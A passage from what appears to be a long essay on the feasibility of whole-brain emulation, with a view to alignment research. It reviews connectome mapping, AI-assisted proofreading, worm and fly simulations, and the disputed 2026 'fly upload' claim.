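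Zanichelli and colleagues also divide the work into three capabilities: recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its wiring and modelling it on a computer. They roughly merge scanning and translation, which were separate in 2008, and add recording, which was then mainly a way to test models. Nobody has learned to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, so their pipeline starts with a living brain instead of the dead one in Sandberg and Bostrom's.

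The 2025 authors set a threshold for calling something an emulation at all. In the final version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a minimal brain emulation has to meet five conditions:

- It includes approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate map of the synapses constrains its connections.
- It represents different types of cell.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, which treat the whole cell as a single unit without branches.
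- It runs at the timescale of individual spikes.

This is close to level 4 in the 2008 roadmap. The preprint set the threshold for a "whole brain" model at 90% of the neurons, and the final version raised it to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

A model can meet the definition without being accurate, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate question. The definition also leaves out plasticity, so an emulation that cannot learn could qualify. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected such a mind to be severely confused. An emulated alignment researcher would therefore have to meet a much higher standard than the definition sets.

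The report's main finding is a shortage of data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares the data neuroscientists have to a few minutes of blurry black-and-white footage, when they want a library of hour-long colour films. They also have the wrong kinds of data. Researchers rarely map the wiring and record the brain activity of the same animal, and when they do, the map usually lacks the molecular detail a model needs.

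When researchers only observe neurons, many different models also fit the recording. Sandberg and Bostrom had already cited experiments in which different combinations of ion channels produced the same activity in a neuron. To tell such models apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what the others do. They can do the switching with optogenetics, for instance, which makes chosen cells respond to light.

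Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, or perhaps 5,000 counting neighbouring fields. They hope the report will recruit more, and at least one author has a financial interest, since Shiu owns part of the company Eon Systems. Readers might therefore discount the more hopeful passages somewhat. The finding about data is harder to attribute to optimism, because it means that the hard part of the job remains.

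### What 2008 expected and what happened

The table compares the 2008 expectations with the state of the field as described by Zanichelli and colleagues and in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which reprints the final summary.

| | Expected in 2008 | By 2025 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording living brains | Useful mainly for testing models | About 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch single spikes | Every spike across a whole brain, in any animal |
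| Mapping wiring | A detailed map of cortical circuits "in the very near future" | Complete maps of the worm and fruit fly, and about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex | Any whole mammalian brain, and cheap proofreading |
| Inferring function from structure | The hardest and least understood problem | Still unsolved | Wiring, molecules and activity measured in the same animals |
| Brain chemistry | Unknown signalling molecules very likely matter but are easy to add to a model | Most models leave neuromodulators out | Sensors for most of these molecules |
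| Computing | One of the likeliest things to hold back large simulations | Simplified simulations approach human scale | Enough memory and fast enough links between chips |
| First emulations | Nothing prevents an attempt on an invertebrate | Models reproduce particular behaviours of worms and flies | An agreed test, and a model that passes it |

The 2008 roadmap's forecasts were most accurate for technologies that an industry was already improving and least accurate on how soon progress in biology would follow. Sandberg and Bostrom mistakenly rated unknown neuromodulators a minor problem because they expected them to resemble the known ones, though they also called building quantitative models of neuromodulators' effects a sizeable challenge. Adding another molecule to a model is easy once someone has measured its effects, but nobody has done so for most neuromodulators.

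The entry on recording matters most for human emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recording capacity, counting both the number of neurons and the speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But they expect severe physical constraints to keep recordings of every neuron in a whole mammalian brain "extremely challenging for the foreseeable future". They don't call such recordings impossible, but they plan as though nobody will have them for people. Wiring maps don't face the same limit, because microscopes can image a fixed brain over many years.

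A human emulation would therefore depend on rules learned from other brains. The 2025 revision proposes collecting complete wiring, molecular and activity data in worms, fish and flies, working out how structure determines function, and then applying the rules to mammals. This revives the 2008 roadmap's concern that the rules might differ between species. A rule that works for a fly's neurons could be wrong for a human's, and the error would be hard to find without whole-brain human recordings.

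### Does copying still need no understanding?

The missing items on the 2025 list all concern what the brain's parts are and how they behave, which Sandberg and Bostrom always said builders would need to know. None is a theory of intelligence, reasoning or consciousness, so in that narrow sense the copying hypothesis has held up.

But that lower level requires a lot of understanding, more than the word "copying" suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons), particular proteins, glia and neuromodulators among the features that might matter. Deciding which to include takes experiments on how neurons work.

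Copying everything in more detail doesn't avoid the problem either. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, sharper images are of limited use for emulations more detailed than level 5, which would require methods that map proteins and smaller molecules throughout the brain. Builders who don't know what matters have to measure more, including some things nobody can yet measure at scale.

AI might also reduce the need for human understanding. If a non-agentic predictor could estimate the strength of synapses from a scan, researchers could copy those strengths into an emulation without understanding why the estimates were right. But the predictor would still have to learn from scans paired with measured synapse strengths, and hardly anyone has collected such data.

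Sandberg and Bostrom predicted that the order in which these problems are solved would affect how much warning the world gets. If computing came last, they expected emulations of steadily more complex animals over many years. If interpreting scans came last, progress could be sudden, because the necessary microscopes and computers would already exist. If only more microscopes were needed, the pace would depend on money. Today the field lacks both a way to infer function and the capacity to scan a large brain. Solving the first problem with AI probably wouldn't produce a human emulation immediately, but much of the remaining work would then depend on funding.

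### The limits of a roadmap

The roadmaps show that nobody has found a physical law that rules out emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the most serious potential obstacles and rated them very unlikely. For example, scanning a dead brain would lose a person's identity if it depended on ongoing electrical activity, but people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped. Ordinary computers would struggle to emulate a brain if thought depended on quantum computing in neurons, but the relevant quantum states should decay around ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate. These ratings were informal judgements and cover only the obstacles that somebody thought of.

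Neither document can show that its list of variables is complete. In 2003 roughly 150 to 200 human receptors still had no known chemical partner, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected work on such receptors to lead to about 50 new transmitters, which they could plan for. They also mentioned a surprising finding from 2008 that worms use protons as a signal to control defecation. They thought it conceivable that human brains have similar mechanisms, which a search based on receptors might miss.

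Researchers can discover a missing variable by building a model that includes everything on the list and seeing whether it still fails. That works only if the data are good enough to rule out a bad measurement of one of the known variables. Even the data on the worm aren't that good, because only about half of its neurons have been recorded. A model of the worm could therefore fail because a variable is missing or because a known one was measured badly.

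## Brain-mapping studies and what AI has sped up

So far, AI has saved more work in mapping the brain's wiring than in any other part of emulation. Nearly all of that saving comes from software that traces neurons through images much more accurately than it used to, leaving people fewer errors to correct. People still have to fix, cut and image the tissue, and AI has changed those steps far less.

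### Imaging with electrons and with light

Every complete connectome to date has come from electron microscopes, whose grey images show cell outlines in very fine detail. To make FlyWire, a 2024 map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, microscopists cut the brain into thin sections and passed electrons through each one. Software then traced the neurons from section to section, and damage to the sections caused mistakes in the map. *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, one of the studies that used FlyWire, lists the usual causes. Branches stopped short where a section was missing, and the software joined the wrong pieces where one had shifted. It also did badly on some neurons that looked unusually dark, possibly because the dissection had damaged them. The researchers corrected these errors by hand. Better software can guess what was on a missing section,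 but there is nothing to check the guess against. X-ray microscopes can image much thicker sections, which would mean fewer cuts, though Zanichelli and colleagues describe the technology as still emerging.

Electron micrographs also lack most of the chemical information an emulation needs, such as where a neuron's ion channels are. Software can recover a little of it. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing neurons, cites work that classified the neurotransmitters at fruit fly synapses from electron micrographs.

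Expansion microscopy can show shape and chemistry in the same piece of tissue, but until recently it didn't show shape well enough to trace every neuron in a sample. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) describe a version that does, called LICONN, in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. They pumped a mixture of fixative and acrylamide, a gel ingredient, through the blood vessels of anaesthetised mice. They cut the brains into slices 50 micrometres thick, bound the proteins to a gel that swells in water, and softened the tissue with heat and detergent until it could expand about fourfold. A second swelling gel brought the total expansion to about 16 times in every direction. They then added a dye that sticks to almost every kind of protein, which made the cells visible under an ordinary laboratory light microscope.

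After expansion, the microscope could separate details about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 nanometres apart in depth, at the tissue's original scale. The depth resolution is coarser than the 10 to 20 nanometres that Schons considers necessary. Tavakoli and colleagues tested whether people could still follow the neurons by having them trace some that also carried a fluorescent marker, which was hidden from the tracers. The tracers took a wrong path on one of 37 stretches of axon. On dendrites they found 259 of 289 spines, the small protrusions where most excitatory synapses sit. That is good enough for many studies of circuits, but missing a tenth of the spines would be a serious loss in a copy of a particular person.

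Imaging about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex took 6.5 hours, at 17 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. A cubic millimetre is a thousand times larger, so one microscope running continuously at this speed would need about nine months to image it. The sample was also only 22 micrometres deep. In a separate test, the researchers reached 205 micrometres by imaging a layer, shaving most of it off and imaging the next, twelve times over.

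Because the tissue keeps its proteins, antibodies can label specific ones. Tavakoli and colleagues used antibodies to tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses, to find one kind of glutamate receptor, and to locate gap junctions between astrocytes (a kind of glia). Electron microscopy maps usually omit gap junctions because detecting them takes especially high resolution.

The method depends on laboratory skill that no predictor can replace. For example, the expansion worked only with good sodium acrylate, and its quality varied from batch to batch. A human brain might also need a different recipe, since the mice received acrylamide during fixation and a brain already in storage would not have.

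### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of cortex

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 16 years of manual work for 302 neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) puts the cost at about $16,500 per neuron and counts nine further complete worm maps since. FlyWire, a map of a fly brain, covers about 140,000 neurons, which researchers digitised over five years. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, so a whole fly brain takes roughly 47,000 to 70,000 hours, or 23 to 35 years of one person's full-time work. A newer map covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,000 neurons, according to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026). Recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron.

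The step from flies to mammals is bigger than the difference in neuron counts. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping tools, estimates that it is around 6,500 times the size. The mouse brain therefore has about 13 times as much tissue per neuron, and each neuron's branches run further and pass more neighbours. According to Schons, proofreading a mouse neuron takes 40 hours or more, which is roughly a hundred times as long as a fly neuron takes.

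More than 100 scientists in the MICrONS project have recorded and mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, less than 1% of the whole (New York Times, 2025). In 1979 Francis Crick, quoted in the article, thought a full account of that much brain would always be out of reach. The project produced 1.6 petabytes of data, and the map contains half a billion connections, according to Princeton University (2025).

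Software traced those connections, but people have checked only some of the neurons thoroughly. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the project's main paper, reports 1,046,656 proofreading edits up to September 2024. Some neurons are still more complete than others, because scientists worked on the ones they needed for particular studies. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, for instance, trained proofreaders corrected all the neurons sending signals, while a program called NEURD cleaned up the neurons receiving them and the ones used for comparison. This is sensible when looking for a general wiring rule, because mistakes in individual cells can average out. An emulation of one person can't rely on averaging in the same way, because it has to get that person's particular connections right.

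The largest human map is also about a cubic millimetre of cortex. Google Research and Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard published it in 2024 after ten years of work. The sample is about 3 millimetres wide, and Google Research has opened the map to outside scientists to proofread and refine. Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* describes unexpected structures called "axon whorls", in which long axons loop around themselves. Nobody knows what they do. An emulation could still copy them if the tracing software doesn't treat them as errors, which is a point in favour of copying over understanding.

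According to Schons, researchers have also imaged sizeable pieces of tissue from ten other organisms, but nobody has proofread the data, so it generally can't be used to model brains.

### Zebrafish and whole mouse brains

The most advanced attempt to map a whole vertebrate brain after recording its activity uses a larval zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed behavioural tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. They succeeded after hundreds of attempts, and the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Google Research plans to combine the wiring map with models that forecast the fish's neural activity. By late 2025 software had finished segmenting several larval brains and people were proofreading the results. Schons expected the full connectome of the recorded fish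 in 2026. Januszewski and Rieger listed a whole larval zebrafish among the brains Google had helped to map by April 2026, but did not say how much of the proofreading was complete.

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Google has also started mapping a small section.

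Also in 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years and produce some 500 petabytes of images. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion, and the project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. His estimate is lower than Wellcome's mostly because he assumes software will soon do nearly all the proofreading.

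### What AI has taken over

Modern tracing programs usually work in stages. A flood-filling network, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2018, starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outwards, adding neighbouring voxels that it classifies as part of the same cell. Developers tune it to avoid fusing separate neurons, even if that leaves each neuron in many pieces. A later program joins the pieces, and people correct the remaining errors.

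Tavakoli and colleagues measured the errors at each stage on a block of mouse hippocampus by checking the results against 99 hand-traced stretches of axon and dendrite. The flood-filling network fused none of the stretches but broke them in 413 places. Automatic joining cut the breaks to 31. After people proofread the entire block, no breaks remained in the axons or the trunks of the dendrites, but 2.8% of the spines were still attached to the wrong place. If the same fraction of a human brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses were assigned to the wrong neurons, there would be nearly 3 trillion errors, and nobody knows whether a person's abilities would survive them.

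The largest measured gain comes from PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025. It starts with neurons split into too many pieces and searches for the best way to join them, using a classifier trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to score how realistic each joined shape looks. On mouse cortex, it cut axon-tracing errors about tenfold compared with the best earlier method. Rieger and colleagues credit it with reducing the manual work for a mouse brain by a factor of 84, but that is a best case, which compares the new speed with earlier estimates of how long the work would take by hand.

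An 84-fold reduction would cut Wellcome's proofreading figure from $7–21 billion to $83–250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. Further gains in software could then save at most around half the cost of the map, unless imaging also becomes cheaper.

PATHFINDER still left about 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of wiring, so it would have millions of errors to fix by hand. Rieger and colleagues tried to reduce them with MoGen, a model that generates artificial pieces of neuron as clouds of 8,192 points. They trained the shape classifier on generated pieces that were deliberately implausible, as if two neurons had fused, to give it more practice at rejecting bad joins. When these made up 10% of the classifier's bad examples, the error rate fell to 0.76 per millimetre. The improvement is only 4.4%, but for a whole mouse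 brain it would save an estimated 157 years of one person's work, several times the total proofreading effort for recently mapped insect brains.

Rieger and colleagues also tested how much of the real training data they could replace with artificial data. The classifier scored 93.9% when it trained only on real examples, 94.6% when a tenth of them were replaced, and 66.7% when all of the replaceable examples were artificial. People will therefore probably have to keep proofreading some real neurons to train the software.

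The shape classifier is already close to the proposal's non-agentic predictor. It returns a score, and the people running it set the minimum score for accepting a join. It can only recognise the kinds of shape it has learned. Its developers trained it on mouse axons, so it might reject a genuine axon whorl in a human brain because the whorl looks like a mistake. Retraining it on human tissue would help, but people would first have to proofread enough of that tissue.

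Other groups are automating the same work. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a system that joins broken invertebrate neurons based on the shapes of the fragments and their synapses. Its developers used it to add joins automatically to an unfinished reconstruction. For *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), Brown, Farkas and colleagues collected more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and trained a single model on them to correct breaks and fusions in all four. Much of the past decade's manual proofreading is now training data for programs that might take over the task.

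Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), at E11 Bio, are trying to make the images themselves easier to trace. Their method, PRISM, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, like a barcode, so software can recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell. It improved tracing accuracy in a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus. But the neurons have to make the barcode proteins, which requires genetically altering them while the animal is alive. An alignment researcher would presumably need the same treatment throughout the brain before death, and a brain already in storage could not benefit.

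For now, people still do the last check by hand, typically researchers, graduate students and technicians. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes automatic segmentation as exceptionally accurate but still needing proofreading before a large connectome is free of errors. Januszewski and Rieger, who work on PATHFINDER and MoGen, wrote in April 2026 that human verification remained the most time-consuming step.

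### How much checking a human brain would need

Suppose an expert needs 3.5 hours to proofread each human neuron. Proofreading all 86 billion would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold reduction in proofreading time carried over from mice to people, the work would still take 3.6 billion hours, or 1.8 million working years.

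The starting figure may well be too low. It is less than a tenth of Schons's 40 hours for a mouse neuron, and human neurons are unlikely to be easier. Rieger and colleagues start from an estimate of 300,000 person-years of manual work for a mouse brain, or about 8.6 hours per neuron. The work can also be estimated from brain volume. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,700 working years, very close to the 3,600 that comes from dividing 300,000 by 84. The rate therefore looks like the speed of a person using PATHFINDER, not of the program running alone. The third row of the table applies this rate to a human brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres.

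| Starting point | Hours for a human brain by hand | Hours with PATHFINDER |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours per neuron (assumed) | 300 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 8.6 hours per neuron (from the mouse estimate) | 740 billion | 8.8 billion |
| 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour with PATHFINDER | 1.7 trillion | 21 billion |
| 40 hours per neuron (Schons, for a mouse) | 3.4 trillion | 41 billion |

A thousand proofreaders working for five years would supply 10 million hours. To fit within that, software would have to cut the remaining work by a further factor of about 360 on the lowest estimate and 4,100 on the highest. Anywhere in this range, that would take two more advances as large as PATHFINDER. The gap in price is similar. Schons calculates that a billion-dollar human connectome would have to cost about one cent per neuron, whereas proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000. Even if PATHFINDER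 brings that down to $12, the price would still have to fall more than a thousandfold.

There is still a long way to go, but proofreading suits a system that only predicts. The images already exist, each question has a definite answer, and experts have recorded hundreds of thousands of answers for training. Schons reports that many experts expect proofreading to be more or less solved soon. They may be right, but some of the remaining errors will come from lost or damaged sections, which software can't repair with certainty.

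### What a wiring map leaves out

Even a perfect connectome would not show how synapses behave in action, such as how quickly a synapse weakens with repeated use. Nobody can record this behavior across a whole human brain.

Receptor labels would narrow the gap. The synapses that the 2008 roadmap calls "silent" lack a receptor that active ones have, so LICONN could in principle tell the two apart with an antibody for that receptor. The antibody would have to still work after the heat and detergent, and only some antibodies do. The bigger difficulty is that davidad expects dozens of kinds of membrane protein to matter, whereas Tavakoli and colleagues typically labelled two proteins at a time alongside the general protein dye.

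They found a partial way around this with AI. They measured two synaptic proteins, bassoon and SHANK2, at about 16,000 excitatory synapses, then trained neural networks to predict where those proteins would be from the shape of the tissue alone. On tissue outside the training set, the predictions located whole synapses with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The emulation proposal needs predictions like these to replace physical measurements.

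But bassoon and SHANK2 are structural proteins that form dense patches visible in the image. Tavakoli and colleagues didn't attempt the same prediction for inhibitory synapses, which have less distinct structures. The number of receptors at a synapse, or how readily they open, may leave no visible trace.

The map also omits the brain's chemical state. LICONN anchors proteins to the gel, so small molecules such as dopamine presumably wash away, and electron micrographs don't show how much dopamine was present either. The missing levels may not matter much, because a person's dopamine levels change all the time and an emulation could probably start from typical ones. But its builders would still need to know how each neuron responds to dopamine, and that depends on receptors that current maps don't show.

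## Simulations built from wiring maps

The most direct way to find out how much a connectome leaves out is to simulate it and compare the simulation with the animal. Researchers have mostly tried this with the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The fly models have made better predictions so far, even though the worm looks like the easier case because a fly's brain has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm's whole body.

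### Why nobody has emulated a worm

The worm's 302 neurons have about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions between them. The map shows where these are, but not how each neuron responds to its inputs. To measure that directly, researchers have to cut through the worm's outer layer, hold the animal still and press an electrode against one neuron, or a few at most. They have done this for only a small part of the nervous system. Biologists also think the voltage in most of the neurons rises and falls gradually instead of spiking, so a model has to get the size of each response right as well as its timing.

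Recordings of many neurons at once are short and slow. One of the larger datasets that Zanichelli and colleagues describe covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes each, at 1.7 images a second. The wiring maps come from other worms, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity may therefore not match any real worm. According to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, a whole-worm model would need several kinds of experiment on the same animal, and data from many animals.

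Some of the worm's signals travel outside the wiring. In 2023, Randi and colleagues switched on single neurons with light while recording others in the head, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from the map's predictions. One reason is that neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act on cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation accounts for them.

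OpenWorm, a community project that began around 2011, tried to model the worm from its ion channels up to its movements. Few of those channels had been measured electrically, so the developers estimated how the rest behaved from related channels in other animals. The virtual worm could crawl, but signals went only from its neurons to its body, so nothing it touched or did affected its brain.

BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team in China published in 2024, closes that loop. A virtual worm with 96 muscles swims through a simulated fluid, and the concentration of food around it changes the input to its sensory neurons. Those neurons drive others, which contract the muscles. The model divides each neuron into many compartments and includes 14 types of ion channel. The worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag.

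Much of this came from fitting the model to data. The developers checked five neurons against electrode recordings and gave the others properties based on their functional group. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. They didn't strictly require each synapse to fit its neurotransmitter, so a synapse that excites its target in a real worm might inhibit it in the model. The model's correlations between neurons differed from the recorded ones by a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even a closer match wouldn't show that the developers had found the worm's real synaptic strengths, because they tuned the model to reproduce recorded activity.

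Accounts differ on how many of the worm's neurons the model covers. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a simulation of all 302, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 and list the rest as work still to do. Either way, the model simplifies the senses, and the virtual worm does little besides approach food. Real worms also learn which smells go with food, seek out their preferred temperature and sleep.

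In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically disturbing the worm's neurons and recording the effects, to measure how every neuron responds to its inputs. They expected the experiments to take thousands of hours.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used much cruder neurons than BAAIWorm's. They took the wiring of 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map and treated every neuron as the same simple device, a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Inputs push its voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting level. If it reaches a threshold first, the neuron spikes and resets. The voltage *v* follows the equation

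d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*))/*T*

where *V* is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds and *g* is the input from other neurons, which fades over about 5 milliseconds. Each time a neuron spikes, *g* in its target changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. The threshold is −45 millivolts. By these equations, a resting neuron spikes when about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at the same moment.

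Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on its neurotransmitter, which software had predicted from the electron micrographs. Shiu and colleagues counted a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output synapses appeared to use GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. They took the voltages and timings from earlier work on flies. They tuned only the 0.275 millivolts, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding motor neuron, MN9, to about 80% of its maximum rate.

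MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the real wiring, sugar input made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The tuning alone therefore can't explain why the model responds to sugar.

The researchers then tested the model's predictions in live flies. They engineered flies in which light would activate a single type of neuron, tested 106 types this way, and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would extend it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no such effect, 4 extended the proboscis. The researchers also silenced six neuron types that the model predicted were necessary for the response to water, and five of them affected that response.

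Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons labelled Ir94e help attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons do. In live flies, activating the Ir94e neurons suppressed the response to weak but not strong sugar, while activating the bitter-sensing neurons suppressed both.

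The grooming test was similar. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and recordings from live flies matched this prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody had tested this explanation in a fly.

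Of the 164 predictions from Shiu's model, 91% were correct. The light test made a high score easier to get, because only 14 of its 106 neuron types extended the proboscis. A model that always predicted no extension would have scored 87% on that test, compared with 95% for Shiu's model. Excluding the light test, the accuracy of Shiu's model was 84%.

The failures suggest that the map lacked information about neurons' baseline activity and neuropeptide signaling. Neurons in the model stay silent until excited, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This probably explains why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to start feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also underestimated the role of another cell type, Usnea. When the researchers blocked a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, feeding changed in the same way as when they silenced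 the cells, which suggests that Usnea works through neuropeptides.

The predicted neurotransmitters mattered too. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory instead of inhibitory, false positives in the light test rose from 1% to 16% and the bitter-sensing neurons stopped inhibiting the feeding response. Software clearly improved the model by predicting a property that nobody had measured at each synapse, which is one of the best examples so far of what a predictor could contribute to emulation.

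The fly model is crude, yet it did well while far more detailed models struggle with the worm, probably in part because it was tested on easier questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked which neurons turn a reflex on or off, and warned that the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. They chose reflexes with well-known inputs and outputs, and they expect the model to do badly in circuits with a lot of neuromodulation or constant inhibition. Wiring and neurotransmitters may largely determine a fast, innate reflex, but a researcher working on a proof for several hours relies heavily on memory and on slow changes in brain chemistry, which the model doesn't include.

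### Training the missing values on a task

Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to recover the differences between neurons. Their model of the pathways that detect motion has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. These pathways consist of columns that repeat across the eye, so the researchers combined several partial maps and tiled the result across the visual field.

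They kept the wiring fixed and assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties. That left 734 unknown numbers: a response speed and resting voltage for each type of neuron, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the map, they would have had well over a million unknowns.

To find the 734 numbers, the researchers fed video clips to the model's light-sensing cells and used deep learning to train the network to estimate how each part of the scene was moving. A small additional network read the estimate from the neurons' activity. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself, and the modelled neurons had to do so.

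Lappalainen and colleagues trained their models without recordings of neural activity, then compared the models' neurons with recordings from 26 published studies. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to dimming, and the median of the ten best models was right for all 32. The models also reproduced the fly's two main groups of motion detectors, T4 neurons for bright edges and T5 neurons for dark ones. They made some mistakes, such as giving Tm4 neurons the wrong response to a brief flash.

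Neither the wiring nor the task was enough by itself. Models with the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted whether a neuron prefers brightening or dimming, but they poorly predicted which direction of motion it prefers. Training on the task also worked badly when the models had only the connections between cell types rather than between individual neurons.

Even together, the wiring and the task didn't determine a unique solution. The researchers trained 50 models, which reached different solutions. In real flies, T4c neurons respond to upward motion. They did so in some of the models, but in others they responded to downward motion, and in a third group to neither. The average task error was 5.297 for the correct group, 5.316 for the group with the direction reversed and 5.357 for the rest. Models that reversed T4c's direction therefore had only about 0.4% more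 error, on average, than those that got it right. Recordings of T4c cells would identify the correct group, and choosing that group would also correct the predictions for two other cell types.

The main difference between training on a task and copying a brain is that training finds parameter values that make a circuit useful, whereas copying requires the values that a particular brain had. For motion detection in flies, the two sets of values are close, presumably because evolution pushed every fly towards a similar good solution. No comparable pressure determines what one person remembers or believes. Someone could in principle train the unknown values in a human connectome until the network did good alignment research. The result would be a new AI system with human wiring, and there would be much less reason to trust its motives than those of a faithful copy.

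Lappalainen and colleagues also examined when their method should work, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network as an unknown brain and trained a copy with the same wiring on the same task. The copy's activity correlated with the original's at 0.85 when neurons had 10% of the possible connections, but at only 0.38 when they had 80%. When the copy also had rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. This is encouraging for emulation, because real brains have sparse connections and a predictor might be able to estimate synaptic strengths roughly from a scan. However, each digit network had a single known task, and nobody can write down the task that a whole human brain performs.

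### The "fly upload" of 2026

In early March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the fly walking around a sandpit, looking for pieces of banana and sometimes stopping to groom, while an animation next to it shows dots in the shape of a fly's brain. Eon co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross called it the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce more than one behaviour. Social media posts and some news coverage made stronger claims. Tangermann, in *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, reported the company's claim to have simulated 125,000 neurons and let the result roam a virtual world.

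Eon later explained in a blog post that it had combined existing models of the fly. For the brain, it used the model developed by Shiu, who now works at the company. That model had already passed tests in live flies, but it covers only the brain, and the motor neurons that move a fly's legs are in its nerve cord. The mapped wiring therefore can't have produced the walking on its own.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the model controlled the body without a nerve cord, whether it showed the activity pattern that tracks which way a real fly is facing, and where the data were. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* found "not much evidence" for the claim and was equally sceptical of Eon's aim to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

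Some of the criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, wrote that he had told the company not to say it had uploaded a fly without "damn good evidence", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) called for agreed success criteria and ways to measure them.

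In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed why a realistic video proves little. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. Signals from 148 sensors on the body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, with rewards for matching the movements of real flies.

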